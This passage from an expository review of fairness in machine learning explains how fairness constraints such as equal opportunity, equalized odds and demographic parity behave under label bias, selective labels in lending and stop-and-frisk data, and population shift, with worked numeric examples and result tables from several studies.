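Beyond its limit, the constrained learner rejects everyone in both groups, which satisfies equal opportunity exactly. The constraint then leaves group A worse off without helping group B.

Sharma and Deshpande (2024) prove in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. So in this model, collecting more of the same data cannot let a learner recover from the bias if either inequality fails.

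The proof also gives a simpler explanation of why the constraint works. Suppose someone in group B has a probability $q$ of a favorable true label. If the only fault is that a random fraction $\nu$ of the group's favorable labels are flipped, the probability of a favorable recorded label is $(1-\nu)q$. With 25% flipped, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.45 and 0.30. The applicants are still ranked correctly, but the usual threshold of 0.5 now rejects them all. Equal opportunity lowers group B's threshold to between 0.30 and 0.45, which separates them correctly again. When the mislabeled people share a proxy, the flips change the ranking itself. A qualified person from the distrusted district then ranks no higher than an unqualified one, and no single threshold for group B can correct that.

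Sharma and Deshpande also show that the inequalities are still sufficient if the error varies from person to person, as long as it never exceeds a bound below one half. For an arbitrary population, the inequalities guarantee the right decision only for people whose probability of a favorable true label is not too close to one half.

Another result applies to any type of model, provided that the best one satisfies equal opportunity on the true data and stays the best when the probabilities are slightly distorted. For example, if that model stays the best under distortions of up to 5% and group B is a fifth of the population, equal opportunity can correct label flips of up to 25%.

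Bias can also accumulate, as when each stage of a hiring process further distorts the records. In the worked case, if each stage flips a tenth of group B's remaining favorable labels, 19% of the original favorable labels are wrong after two stages, which is too many for ordinary training. After four stages, 34% are wrong, which is too many for the constrained learner as well.

The two papers disagree about demographic parity. Blum and Stangl conclude that it cannot recover the best classifier. In their example, half of group B's qualified people are missing from the records. The best classifier approves half of group A but only a third of the group B people who remain, so it fails parity when parity is measured on the records. Sharma and Deshpande derive conditions under which parity does recover the best classifier. Their result is convincing when the only bias is flipped labels, because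 changing a label does not change whom a classifier approves. The limit is then the same as for equal opportunity (1/3 in the worked case). When favorable and unfavorable records go missing at different rates, their theorem seems too broad as stated, since Blum and Stangl's counterexample meets its conditions.

### Unequal base rates and limited data

Few real datasets satisfy all of these assumptions. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) built software that adds a chosen bias to clean data, trains a model with or without a fairness constraint, and compares its predictions with those of the best classifier. They tested equalized odds, mainly on data with some of the minority group's favorable examples removed. In theory, equalized odds can correct the bias this removal causes, but not flipped labels.

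The simulated population had three features, a 20% minority and an error of 0.4. The constrained model had only seven parameters but still needed a lot of data. Averaged over different amounts of bias, it agreed with the best classifier on 83.7% of test cases with 300 training examples, 94.2% with 3,000 and 98.2% with 30,000. With 300 examples and 90% of the minority's favorable records removed, agreement within the minority was about 64%.

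When the bias was mild, the constraint could make the model worse. With 3,000 training examples, the unconstrained model came closer to the best classifier than the constrained model did when at most 20% of the minority's favorable records were missing. A developer who doesn't know how biased the records are therefore can't assume that adding a constraint is safer.

Unequal base rates caused a failure that more data would not fix. When the best classifier approved 50% of the minority and 80% of the majority, the constrained model agreed with it on only 42.3% of minority cases, less than a coin toss would on average. This simulation used 30,000 training examples, with 40% of the minority's favorable records removed. The cause is that the best classifier itself no longer has equal true positive rates. If it approves a share $p$ of a group, its true positive rate is

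$$\frac{p(1-\eta)}{p(1-\eta) + (1-p)\eta}$$

With $\eta = 0.4$, this is 60% for the minority and 86% for the majority. Equal opportunity would exclude the best classifier for the same reason.

Akpinar and colleagues also gave the two groups different rates of label error. Agreement within the minority fell as the difference between the rates grew. This confirms that equalized odds cannot handle label bias, but it does not test equal opportunity under the one-way label flips in Blum and Stangl's theorem.

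Whether the perfect model satisfies equal opportunity depends on the direction of the label flips. Suppose the evaluators in the opening example also recorded 10 of group B's unqualified applicants as qualified. The records would then list 40 qualified people in group B, of whom the perfect model approves 30. Its true positive rate on the records would be 75% for group B and 100% for group A, so it would fail equal opportunity too. Evaluators who are careless as well as prejudiced could easily produce records like these.

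Baumann and his coauthors have built a generator of synthetic data for studying such combinations. Users can set bias in the features and in the labels separately, and each can come from measurement bias, in which the record misstates the facts, or historical bias, in which past injustice has changed the facts themselves. They argue that most remedies ignore which type of bias is present, so they use the generator to examine how biases interact and to test adjustments made after training.

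*ProbLog4Fairness*, which uses a modified version of the generator, combines measurement and historical bias into one parameter because they have the same mathematical effect on the label. But the difference matters to a lender. If clerks failed to record some of group B's repayments, correcting the labels would make the model better at predicting who repays. If discrimination by employers actually caused more defaults in group B, the same correction would make those predictions worse, though the lender might still consider it fair. The labels look the same in both cases, so the lender has to find out how they came about.

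Even when the labels are correct, a constraint can fail because the model's predictions are inaccurate. Osei (2026), in *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, studied a decision-maker who divides a budget among people according to their predicted incomes, under a constraint that the average predicted benefit be equal across groups. In American census data, the constraint left 34.4% of the original disparity in California and 35.7% in Texas, measured by true income. In simulations, the average gap did not shrink as the population grew.

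### Fairness penalties trained on corrupted labels

In the 2026 study of image segmentation, the researchers shrank some of the outlines that annotators had drawn in photographs of women but left those for men unchanged. As they shrank more outlines, the gap measured against these labels narrowed, while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0 percentage points. This is called the "biased ruler effect."

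This change came from more corruption, not from a fairness constraint, so these figures alone do not show that closing a measured gap widens the true one. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* also reports a more direct test, in which training penalized differences between the groups. The equalized-odds penalty used error rates computed from the corrupted labels, while the parity penalty used the average probability the model assigned to the object being outlined. The table gives the true gap between groups in percentage points.

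| Training method | Faces, 50% of women's outlines corrupted | Microscope images of cells | Skin lesions, 50% of darker-skin outlines replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.5 | 4.4 | 19.6 |
| Equalized-odds penalty | 5.7 | 3.6 | 13.9 |
| Demographic-parity penalty | 5.6 | 3.4 | 13.6 |
| Both penalties | 5.8 | 3.5 | 13.1 |
| Learning each group's labeling style | 0.5 | 3.6 | 6.7 |

The penalties slightly widened the true gap on faces. They narrowed it on the other two datasets, but also lowered average accuracy by about two points on skin lesions. These results suggest that such penalties can narrow the true gap when labels are biased, but not reliably.

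The method in the last row treats the corruption as a difference in how people labeled the two groups. It learns both labeling styles, then applies the style of the group with the cleaner labels to every new image. On faces, this nearly eliminated the gap and raised accuracy. When all of the women's outlines were corrupted, however, the gap was still 8.9 points, compared with 21.0 without correction. The method depends on someone identifying a group with good labels. If every group's labels are biased, it may reproduce the bias.

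### Reweighting the records

Another response to label bias is to estimate the true labels and train on those. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, propose a way to do this by changing the weight of each example instead of its label. They argue that training on altered labels might legally count as training on falsified data.

Their method rests on two assumptions about the unseen true labels. The true labels satisfy the chosen fairness criterion, and the recorded labels are as close to them as possible, given that they contain a certain amount of bias. Closeness here means a small *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. From these assumptions it follows that

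$$P_{\text{true}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{recorded}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda c(x, y)}$$

where $c$ expresses the fairness criterion and $\lambda$ the strength of the bias. For demographic parity, this means that prejudice has multiplied the odds of a favorable label by the same factor for everyone in a group. If someone's true odds are 3 to 1 and the factor is 1/3, the recorded odds are 1 to 1. Giving favorable examples from that group three times the weight of unfavorable ones restores the true odds.

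The developer doesn't need to know the factor in advance. The procedure trains a model, checks whether it satisfies the criterion, increases the weight of favorable examples from any group with too few approvals, and trains again. Jiang and Nachum prove that with the right weights, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true labels with some kinds of people counting for more than others. If the model is flexible enough, its predictions approach the true label probabilities as the data grow.

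They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after relabeling a random 20% of the training images as "2." The table shows accuracy on correctly labeled test images.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biased labels, no correction | 88.18% |
| Adjusting the outputs after training | 89.79% |
| Adding the constraint during training | 94.05% |
| Reweighting | 96.16% |
| True labels | 97.85% |

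Reweighting recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the researchers had specified for all three correction methods that 10% of the images should be twos. To do the same, a lender would have to know group B's true base rate, which is often what is in dispute.

The other experiments used five standard datasets on crime, credit, income, bank marketing and reoffending. Reweighting often produced the smallest fairness violation of the methods compared, but the researchers could test only against the recorded labels, so these results cannot show that it recovered the true labels. Some of the models were also too inaccurate to be of much use. On the data about crime in American communities, enforcing demographic parity raised the error rate from 11.6% to 30.1%, about the same error rate as predicting low crime everywhere.

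The assumption about odds is more restrictive than it looks. If evaluators flip 40% of group B's favorable labels at random, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.54, which divides the odds by 7.7. A true probability of 0.1 becomes 0.06, which divides the odds by only 1.7, so no single weight reverses both changes exactly.

An approximate correction can still lead to the right decisions. In the random version of the opening example, multiplying the weight of group B's 30 favorable labels by 7/3 makes them count as much as its 70 unfavorable ones. Among the 50 qualified people, favorable labels then have a total weight of 70 and unfavorable ones 20, so the model approves all 50. Blum and Stangl prove that this reweighting always recovers the best classifier in their model when random flips are the only fault. Reweighting fails in the marked version because the qualified people from the distrusted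 district have no favorable labels to weight more heavily.

Reweighting can also fail when flipped labels and missing records cancel out in the overall rate of favorable labels. In an example from Blum and Stangl, a quarter of the people in each group are qualified, including 100 of the 400 in group B. The records omit two-thirds of group B's 300 unqualified people and give half of its qualified people the wrong label. This leaves 50 favorable labels out of 200, which is the expected quarter, so a developer who compares the groups finds nothing to reweight. But group B's qualified people are split evenly between favorable and unfavorable labels, and a slightly higher rate of flipping would make ordinary training reject the whole group. The equal opportunity constraint still recovers the best classifier in this example.

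## Records that leave out people whom past decisions rejected

A lender has no labels for the applicants it rejected, so correcting wrong labels cannot fill this gap in its records. Researchers call this *censoring*, or the *selective labels* problem. Courts have the same problem because they can observe whether defendants skip a hearing only if they released them.

Lenders often respond by treating the people they approved as if they were the whole population. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that the credit industry calls this practice "known good-bad" and that most fair-learning methods do not adjust for the missing people. The practice depends on premise (b), that the people in the records represent the people the model will be used on.

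### Equal rates among past approvals

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 creditworthy applicants, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. A lender approved applicants in group A who scored above 0.2 and applicants in group B who scored above 0.6. A developer fits a model to the lender's records under an equal opportunity constraint and gets thresholds of 0.4 for group A and 0.7 for group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
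|---|---|---|
| Old lender's cut-off | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Creditworthy people in the records | 800 | 400 |
| New threshold | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Creditworthy people above the new threshold | 600 | 300 |
| Acceptance rate among recorded creditworthy people | 75% | 75% |
| Acceptance rate among all creditworthy applicants | 60% | 30% |

Every label here is correct and the model passes the test on the records, but a creditworthy applicant from group A is twice as likely to get a loan as one from group B.

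Choosing a different rate would not help. As long as the new thresholds are no lower than the old cut-offs, a model that accepts a share $t$ of the recorded creditworthy people in each group accepts $0.8t$ of all creditworthy people in group A and $0.4t$ in group B. The ratio stays at two to one, as it was under the old lender. To accept 60% of both groups, the developer would have to lower group B's threshold to 0.4, but the lender has no repayment data on anyone in group B between 0.4 and 0.6.

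(Demographic parity, which uses no labels, escapes this problem if the lender has kept its rejected applications.)

### Disparate benefit of the doubt

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, worked out when a model that meets a fairness constraint on the records is still unfair in the population it will be used on. They call this remaining unfairness *residual unfairness*.

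Let $F_g^{\text{rec}}(\theta)$ be the share of group $g$'s recorded creditworthy people who score at or below $\theta$, and $F_g^{\text{all}}(\theta)$ the same share among all the group's creditworthy applicants. Both are false negative rates for a threshold of $\theta$. Their difference measures how far the records misstate the model's refusals:

$$\Delta_g(\theta) = F_g^{\text{rec}}(\theta) - F_g^{\text{all}}(\theta)$$

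If thresholds $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ satisfy equal opportunity on the records, group A's true positive rate among all applicants exceeds group B's by

$$\Delta_A(\theta_A) - \Delta_B(\theta_B)$$

In the example, $\Delta_A(0.4) = 0.25 - 0.40 = -0.15$ and $\Delta_B(0.7) = 0.25 - 0.70 = -0.45$. The difference is 0.30, the gap between 60% and 30%.

Kallus and Zhou attribute the gap to *disparate benefit of the doubt*. The old lender approved creditworthy applicants with lower scores in group A than in group B. The creditworthy people from group B in its records therefore have unusually high scores, and a threshold that most of them clear is too strict for the other creditworthy people in group B.

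The paper makes this precise with *first-order stochastic dominance*. One set of scores dominates another if, at every cut-off, the share of its scores above the cut-off is at least as large as the other set's share. Equivalently, one could pair the scores in the two sets so that the score from the dominant set is never the lower one.

The strong condition is that creditworthy people in group A look worse in the records than they are, and those in group B look better. Formally, the score distribution of all creditworthy applicants stochastically dominates that of the recorded ones in group A, and the reverse holds in group B. Under this condition, no model that satisfies equal opportunity on the records can favor group B, and at least one puts it at a disadvantage. If the distributions also differ at every score between 0 and 1, every such model puts group B at a disadvantage, except those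 that approve everyone or no one.

A lender that wants to make money will seldom meet the strong condition, since it prefers high scores in both groups, but it can still meet the weak condition. The weak condition requires a range of thresholds in which $\Delta_A(\theta) > \Delta_B(\theta')$ for every pair $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and it implies that group B loses whenever both new thresholds fall in that range. In the example, the range from 0.3 to 0.85 qualifies because the records there understate group A's refusal rate by at most 17.5 percentage points and group B's by at least 22.5.

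Kallus and Zhou also simulated 100,000 loan applicants whose chance of past approval depended on their bank accounts and missed payments. Any model that equalized true positive rates on the records at a level between 58% and 95% disadvantaged the underprivileged group among all applicants.

The group that a model disadvantages can depend on who is missing from the records, and it is not always the one an observer would guess. In a set of credit card records, Kallus and Zhou compared people below and above the median age, which was about 32. When they removed the tenth of cardholders with the lowest incomes, models fitted to the rest disadvantaged the younger group over a wide range of thresholds. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the models disadvantaged the older group.

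Missing records do not by themselves cause unfairness. If the old lender had discarded 60% of group B's applications by lottery, the remaining 400 creditworthy people would have had the same spread of scores as the original 1,000, and equal rates among them would have meant equal rates among everyone. Kallus and Zhou prove that no residual unfairness arises when exclusion depends only on the protected attribute. Similarly, Blum and Stangl's theorem on equal opportunity holds despite missing records because their model omits records without regard to the features.

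### Stop-and-frisk in New York

Kallus and Zhou's main empirical case is Stop, Question and Frisk, a New York program in which police stopped people in public, questioned them and sometimes searched them. Officers made around 600,000 stops in 2011, and about 90% of stops led to no evidence of a crime. The data describe only the people they stopped.

The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict whether police would find no weapon when they searched someone suspected of carrying one. Its inputs included the precinct, the person's sex and 30 possible reasons for suspicion that officers could record. The researchers then adjusted the predictions by racial group, in one version to satisfy equal opportunity and in another to satisfy equalized odds. Innocence is the favorable label, so a false negative is an innocent person the model picks out for a stop.

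Kallus and Zhou imagined the police using this model to decide whom to stop anywhere in the city, so the target population is the city's residents. Nobody knows what officers would have written about residents they never stopped, so Kallus and Zhou took each precinct's racial mix from census survey data and assumed that, within each race and precinct, all the other features were distributed as they were among the stops.

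| | Innocent people targeted, stops (equal opportunity) | Innocent people targeted, city (equal opportunity) | Innocent people targeted, city (equalized odds) | Armed people missed, city (equalized odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 17% | 18% |

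Under equal opportunity, the model targeted 11% of innocent people in every group in the records. In the city, it targeted an estimated 11% of innocent white residents, 14–15% of innocent Black residents and 20% of innocent white Hispanic residents. Equalized odds narrowed these differences but did not remove them. Among the recorded stops, that version of the model targeted 14% of innocent people and missed 20% of armed people in every group. In the city, it targeted innocent white residents least often and missed armed white residents most often.

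The city figures are estimates, and their accuracy depends on the assumption behind them. A resident whom officers never stopped probably gave them less cause for suspicion than a neighbor of the same race whom they did stop. The recorded reasons for stops include "furtive movement," and the judge in a discrimination case over the program, *Floyd v. City of New York*, noted that some of the reasons might be proxies for discrimination. The study does show that error rates that are equal among the stops can become unequal once the mix of precincts and races changes, but its exact percentages are less certain.

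### Weighting by the chance of inclusion

Kallus and Zhou obtained the city estimates by *reweighting*, which also offers a remedy. Each recorded person counts in proportion to how many similar people the target population contains. If the target is everyone who applies, the weight is

$$w(x, a) = \frac{1}{P(\text{approved} \mid X = x, A = a)}$$

Suppose the old lender had also approved a tenth of the applicants below each cut-off, chosen by lottery. Its records would then include 460 creditworthy people in group B, 400 who scored above 0.6 and 60 who scored below it. A threshold of 0.7 accepts 300 of these 460, or 65%. Counting each of the 60 ten times, because only a tenth were approved, changes this to 300 out of 1,000, which is the true rate of 30%. The developer can now see the problem and lower group B's threshold to 0.4.

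This requires data on the people the lender rejected. A lender that had discarded their applications would not know that each of the 60 stands for ten people. Kallus and Zhou point out that a separate dataset on the target population can provide the missing information even if it contains no outcomes. The stop-and-frisk study used the census survey for this purpose.

Exclusion must also depend only on features in the records, a condition statisticians call *missing at random*. Suppose that 1,200 people in group B applied with scores below 0.6, half of them creditworthy, and that loan officers chose 120 of them by interview instead of by lottery. The officers choose well, and 108 of the 120 repay. A weight of 10 turns the 108 into 1,080 creditworthy people, when there are really 600. The developer therefore estimates that a threshold of 0.7 accepts 20% of group B's creditworthy applicants,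 when it really accepts 30%. To raise the estimate to 60%, the developer lowers the threshold too far, to about 0.33, which really accepts 67%.

Even when both requirements hold, reweighting fails for people who never had a chance of approval, as in the original example, where group B has no records below 0.6. Real lenders produce gaps like this. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) examined 390,644 applications that LendingClub, an American online lender, received in 2012. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, none to the 180,903 applicants (46% of the total) with credit scores below its minimum of 660. No weight can make the approved borrowers represent those applicants.

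In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could check reweighting against actual repayment because the lender they studied had approved a random sample of applicants. They tried to predict how well a credit model would rank new applicants, measured by the probability that it places a random repayer above a random defaulter. The typical error was 0.123 when they ignored rejected applicants and 0.128 when they reweighted the approved ones. Reweighting did slightly better than ignoring rejected applicants on two measures that emphasize costly mistakes. A method that added the rejected applicants back, with outcomes guessed from prior scores, cut the error to 0.011. These results concern accuracy, but a fairness check uses the same estimates of who would repay.

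Guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants, known as *reject inference*, has limits. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyzes a German bank's records of 9,780 credit applications. The bank accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The bank had declined the people it thought most likely to default, and the reanalysis concludes that the data cannot identify what reject inference is supposed to correct.

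### Decision-makers who know more than the records show

In the interview example, the hidden information helped group B. Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that this can happen systematically, and call it *bias reversal*. They describe a manager who holds Black applicants to a higher standard than white ones and judges partly on unrecorded impressions. The Black applicants who get the job have made an unusually strong impression, so on average they are more productive than their files would suggest. A model trained on employees' productivity then predicts the same high productivity for every Black applicant with a similar file. The model favors Black applicants more when the manager is more biased against them.

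Rambachan and Roth reproduced the effect with stop-and-frisk data from 2008 to 2013, treating officers' stated reasons for a stop as the unrecorded information. As they made the simulated searches more biased against African Americans, a model trained on what the searches found rated fewer African Americans as high risk. The result depends on the label, because models that predicted the decision to search, or that counted everyone unsearched as carrying nothing, inherited the bias.

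The two studies reach different conclusions because they start from different assumptions. In Kallus and Zhou's examples, recorded features explain who is missing, so the scores are correct, but the thresholds are wrong. In Rambachan and Roth's model, the scores are wrong, and there is no fairness constraint. A lender generally can't tell from the records alone which situation it is in, so it has to find out how its loan officers made their decisions.

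Sometimes the way cases are assigned makes it possible to estimate the missing information. New York's bail courts assign defendants to judges almost at random, and some judges release at least 85% of defendants. If a judge released everyone, that judge's records would show the true rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest). Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, estimated that rate by extrapolating from the most lenient judges.

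They found that a conventional risk model, trained on released defendants, scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Correcting for the missing outcomes reduced the model's mean squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the racial gap. The gap came mainly from the inputs. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Adjusting the inputs removed the gap, and removed most of it even when the researchers used only released defendants. The missing outcomes were therefore not the main source of unfairness in this case, perhaps because judges released 72% of all defendants, a far larger share than LendingClub approved.

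### Ranges instead of single answers

A lender without such an accident can still calculate a range. Mansouri limits how much the odds of an outcome may differ between people whose outcomes are known and otherwise similar people whose outcomes are not. Suppose the lender in the lottery example doubts that the lottery was honest, and assumes only that the odds of being creditworthy among the 1,080 rejected applicants below 0.6 are between half and twice the odds among the 120 approved ones, half of whom repaid. Then between a third and two-thirds of the rejected applicants are creditworthy, and a threshold of 0.7 accepts between 25% and 37% of group B's creditworthy applicants.

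Learning the outcomes of some excluded people would narrow this range, but adding more records of the same kind would not. Mansouri tested this on loans with known outcomes by hiding some of the outcomes and then revealing about 16% of those hidden. Revealing the most informative outcomes removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the model's largest errors, compared with 16% for a random selection.

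Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply similar reasoning to fairness. They measure accuracy by the error rate in each group and unfairness by the difference in approval rates between groups. Even without assuming anything about why people are missing from the data, they can sometimes construct a model that is more accurate for both groups than a lender's current one and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Determining the whole trade-off between fairness and accuracy requires the stronger assumptions that exclusion depends only on observed features and that every kind of person had some chance of inclusion.

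### Lenders that retrain on their own approvals

Many lenders retrain their models regularly, and each model determines whose repayment the next one can learn from. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, study this process when loans also change borrowers' later credit scores. They prove that a lender will always find an equal opportunity gap of zero if it checks only the people its current model accepts. Because all of them were accepted, the true positive rate is 100% in both groups.

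Their alternative is to predict the outcomes of rejected applicants and include them in the check. The prediction errors then distort the measured gap. If the lender wants to compare the shares of creditworthy people in groups 1 and 0,

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (r_1 e_1 - r_0 e_0)$$

where $r$ is the share of a group that the lender rejects and $e$ is the average amount by which the predictions overstate creditworthiness among those rejected. If the lender rejects 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, and the predictions are 10 percentage points too high for both, the measured gap is off by 3 points. An algorithm told to shrink the measured gap may do it by exploiting these errors, with no change in the true one.

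Valdrighi and colleagues built a learning algorithm, SELLF, that penalizes both the measured gap and large differences between the people it accepts and the people it rejects. The second penalty pushes it to approve some applicants it would otherwise turn down, so the lender learns whether they repay. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) gave earlier support for this kind of *exploration*. It proves that, under mild conditions, learning from data collected under a fixed approval cut-off produces a worse rule than the lender could have had. If the cut-off was very strict, the learned rule could satisfy demographic parity and still be useless.

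The table shows results from a lending simulation in which each borrower's score rises after a repayment and falls after a default. The lender starts with a balance of 1,000, and the researchers cap the gap in true positive rates at 0.05.

| Method | True gap | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Four existing methods, without outcomes for rejected applicants | 0.30–0.41 | 1,625–1,630 |
| One of those methods, given the true gap | 0.05 | 1,157 |
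| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF, always rejecting the least promising applicants | 0.05 | 1,326 |

SELLF did slightly better than a method that was given the true gap. However, fairness reduced the lender's gain from about 627 to 246, roughly 60%. In a simulation of school admissions, which used a different fairness criterion, no method got the gap below 0.05.

The starting populations came from real data, but the researchers chose simple rules for how people's circumstances change. Their guarantee requires that everyone the lender might reject had some chance of approval earlier. The version of SELLF in the last row breaks that requirement but still met the limit in the lending simulation, which is encouraging for lenders with firm minimum standards. Exploration also harms some borrowers, who will default on the extra loans and end up with lower credit scores than if the lender had refused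 them.

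## Which fairness criteria survive a change in the population

A lender with accurate labels and complete records still relies on premise (c), that next year's applicants resemble the ones its model learned from. If they do not, the model may become unfair, depending on what has changed and which fairness criterion the lender uses.

Each criterion compares a probability across groups, and it continues to hold if the change in population doesn't alter that probability in any group. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which this happens. Demographic parity still holds if the distribution of the features the model uses is unchanged within each group. Equalized odds still holds if the distribution of those features is unchanged among each group's repayers and among each group's defaulters. For equal opportunity,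 it is enough that the distribution is unchanged among each group's repayers.

The table applies the same reasoning to different kinds of change, assuming that the model met the criterion beforehand and nobody has retrained it. "Can fail" means that some changes of that kind break the criterion.

| What changes | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
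| Base rates within groups | Can fail | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| Features within groups, but not what they predict (covariate shift) | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Only the sizes of the protected groups | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The mix of people within a protected group | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Only what the features predict (concept shift) | Holds | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

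### When base rates change

A model accepts a share TPR of a group's repayers and a share FPR of its defaulters. With $p$ for the group's base rate, its acceptance rate is therefore

$$\text{acceptance rate} = p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Suppose groups A and B both have a base rate of 0.5, a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. The model accepts half of each group, and its precision (PPV) is 0.8, meaning that 80% of the people it accepts repay. All four criteria hold. Then an employer of many people in group B closes, and the group's base rate falls to 0.3, but the distribution of features among its repayers and among its defaulters stays the same. The model now accepts 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 of group B, and its precision there is 0.24/0.38 = 0.63. Demographic parity and predictive parity now fail, but equalized odds still holds.

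Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model that satisfies equalized odds will still satisfy it after the share of repayers in a group changes, provided that the repayers and the defaulters in each group have the same features as before. The model bases its decisions on those features, so the same share of repayers will clear the threshold, however many there are, and so will the same share of defaulters. If the model is unfair, the gaps in error rates between groups will also stay the same.

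They also prove an impossibility theorem for demographic parity. The acceptance rate equals $\text{FPR} + p(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$, so when the base rate moves from $p$ to $p'$, the acceptance rate moves by $(p' - p)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$. A model can satisfy parity both before and after the shift only if this movement is the same in both groups:

$$(p'_A - p_A)(\text{TPR}_A - \text{FPR}_A) = (p'_B - p_B)(\text{TPR}_B - \text{FPR}_B)$$

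A useless model meets this condition because its TPR equals its FPR. Otherwise, the two base rates must change by amounts that happen to satisfy the equation. They don't in the example, where the left side is 0 and the right side is −0.12.

Parity can fail even if both base rates change by the same percentage. Suppose group B's base rate had been 0.25 from the start, and the lender had achieved parity by giving that group a lower threshold, with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.35. The model would accept half of each group, and TPR minus FPR would be 0.6 in both. If both base rates then halved, the acceptance rates would be 0.35 in group A and 0.425 in group B. If both base rates instead fell by 20 percentage points, both acceptance rates would be 0.38 and parity would hold.

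Asiaee and Aryan prove a similar theorem for predictive parity. Chouldechova's identity, rearranged in terms of odds, shows the condition:

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

Predictive parity survives only if the odds of repayment change by the same factor in both groups. Equal ratios of TPR to FPR are not enough by themselves to preserve it, although the theorem lists them as a separate case. In the first example, the ratio is 4 in both groups, but precision fell in only one of them.

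In simulations with varying changes in base rates, the equalized-odds gap stayed at about 0.03, while the parity gap ranged from nearly zero to more than 0.2. These simulations satisfied the theorem's assumption by design. The assumption is plausible for a disease whose symptoms stay the same when it becomes more common. It is less plausible in lending, because people who lose their jobs usually report lower incomes when they apply.

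### When features change but their meaning does not

A model that is fair on its training data can become unfair under covariate shift, even though people with given features still repay as often as before. Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) show this on German credit data in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*. They took two methods that equalize true positive rates between men and women on the training data, and applied the resulting models to samples whose mix of features differed increasingly from that data. The gap in true positive rates generally grew with the size of the shift.

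To see why, suppose a model approves all high-income applicants and nobody else. In both groups, half of the applicants have high incomes, and 80% of high-income applicants and 20% of low-income applicants repay. The model therefore has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in each group, as before. A recession then reduces the share of high-income applicants in group B to 20%, but repayment rates at each income level stay the same.

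| Group B | Before | After the base-rate shift above | After the covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% | 32% |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 38% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| Precision | 80% | 63% | 80% |

The base rate falls by almost the same amount in both cases, but different criteria fail. After the covariate shift, group B has 32 repayers, 16 with high incomes and 16 with low incomes. The model has always rejected low-income repayers, but their share of the group's repayers has risen from a fifth to half, so equal opportunity and equalized odds fail.

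Predictive parity holds here only because everyone the model accepts has the same chance of repaying. If it also accepted people with middle incomes, 60% of whom repaid, its precision would depend on how many of them applied.

Sometimes a developer can avoid the problem by choosing features carefully. Singh and colleagues simulated clinics that predict flu from a patient's age group, exposure to the virus and temperature. The clinics measured temperature with different accuracy and saw different proportions of children. Leaving out temperature kept the model's accuracy stable across clinics but increased its violation of equalized odds. Also adding an equalized-odds constraint during training kept the model both accurate and fair. This works because, among people with the same age group and flu status, exposure had the same distribution at every clinic. This approach requires a causal graph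 that correctly shows what differs between clinics, and in some cases no suitable set of features exists.

### When groups grow, shrink or change in composition

The third and fourth rows of the table are easy to confuse. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) defines a demographic shift as a change in how common each value of one attribute is, while everything else stays the same among people who share a value. That attribute need not be the protected one.

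If only the sizes of the protected groups change, all four criteria survive, because each of them uses probabilities within a group, and nothing has changed within either group. The lender's overall approval rate and error rate may still change.

The outcome is different if race is the protected attribute and the proportion of women changes. Suppose the model approves 50% of both men and women in racial group A, but 60% of men and 40% of women in racial group B. If each group has equal numbers of men and women, the model approves half of each group. If women become 80% of the applicants in both groups, the approval rate in group B falls to 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%, while the rate in group A stays at 50%. This gap can appear even if the model treats every individual as it did before and the racial groups stay the same size.

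Parity by race had hidden a difference in approval rates between men and women in group B. Kearns and colleagues searched for similar hidden differences between subgroups. A model with equal approval rates in all four combinations of race and sex would have kept parity by race whatever the proportion of women.

### What unlabeled data cannot reveal

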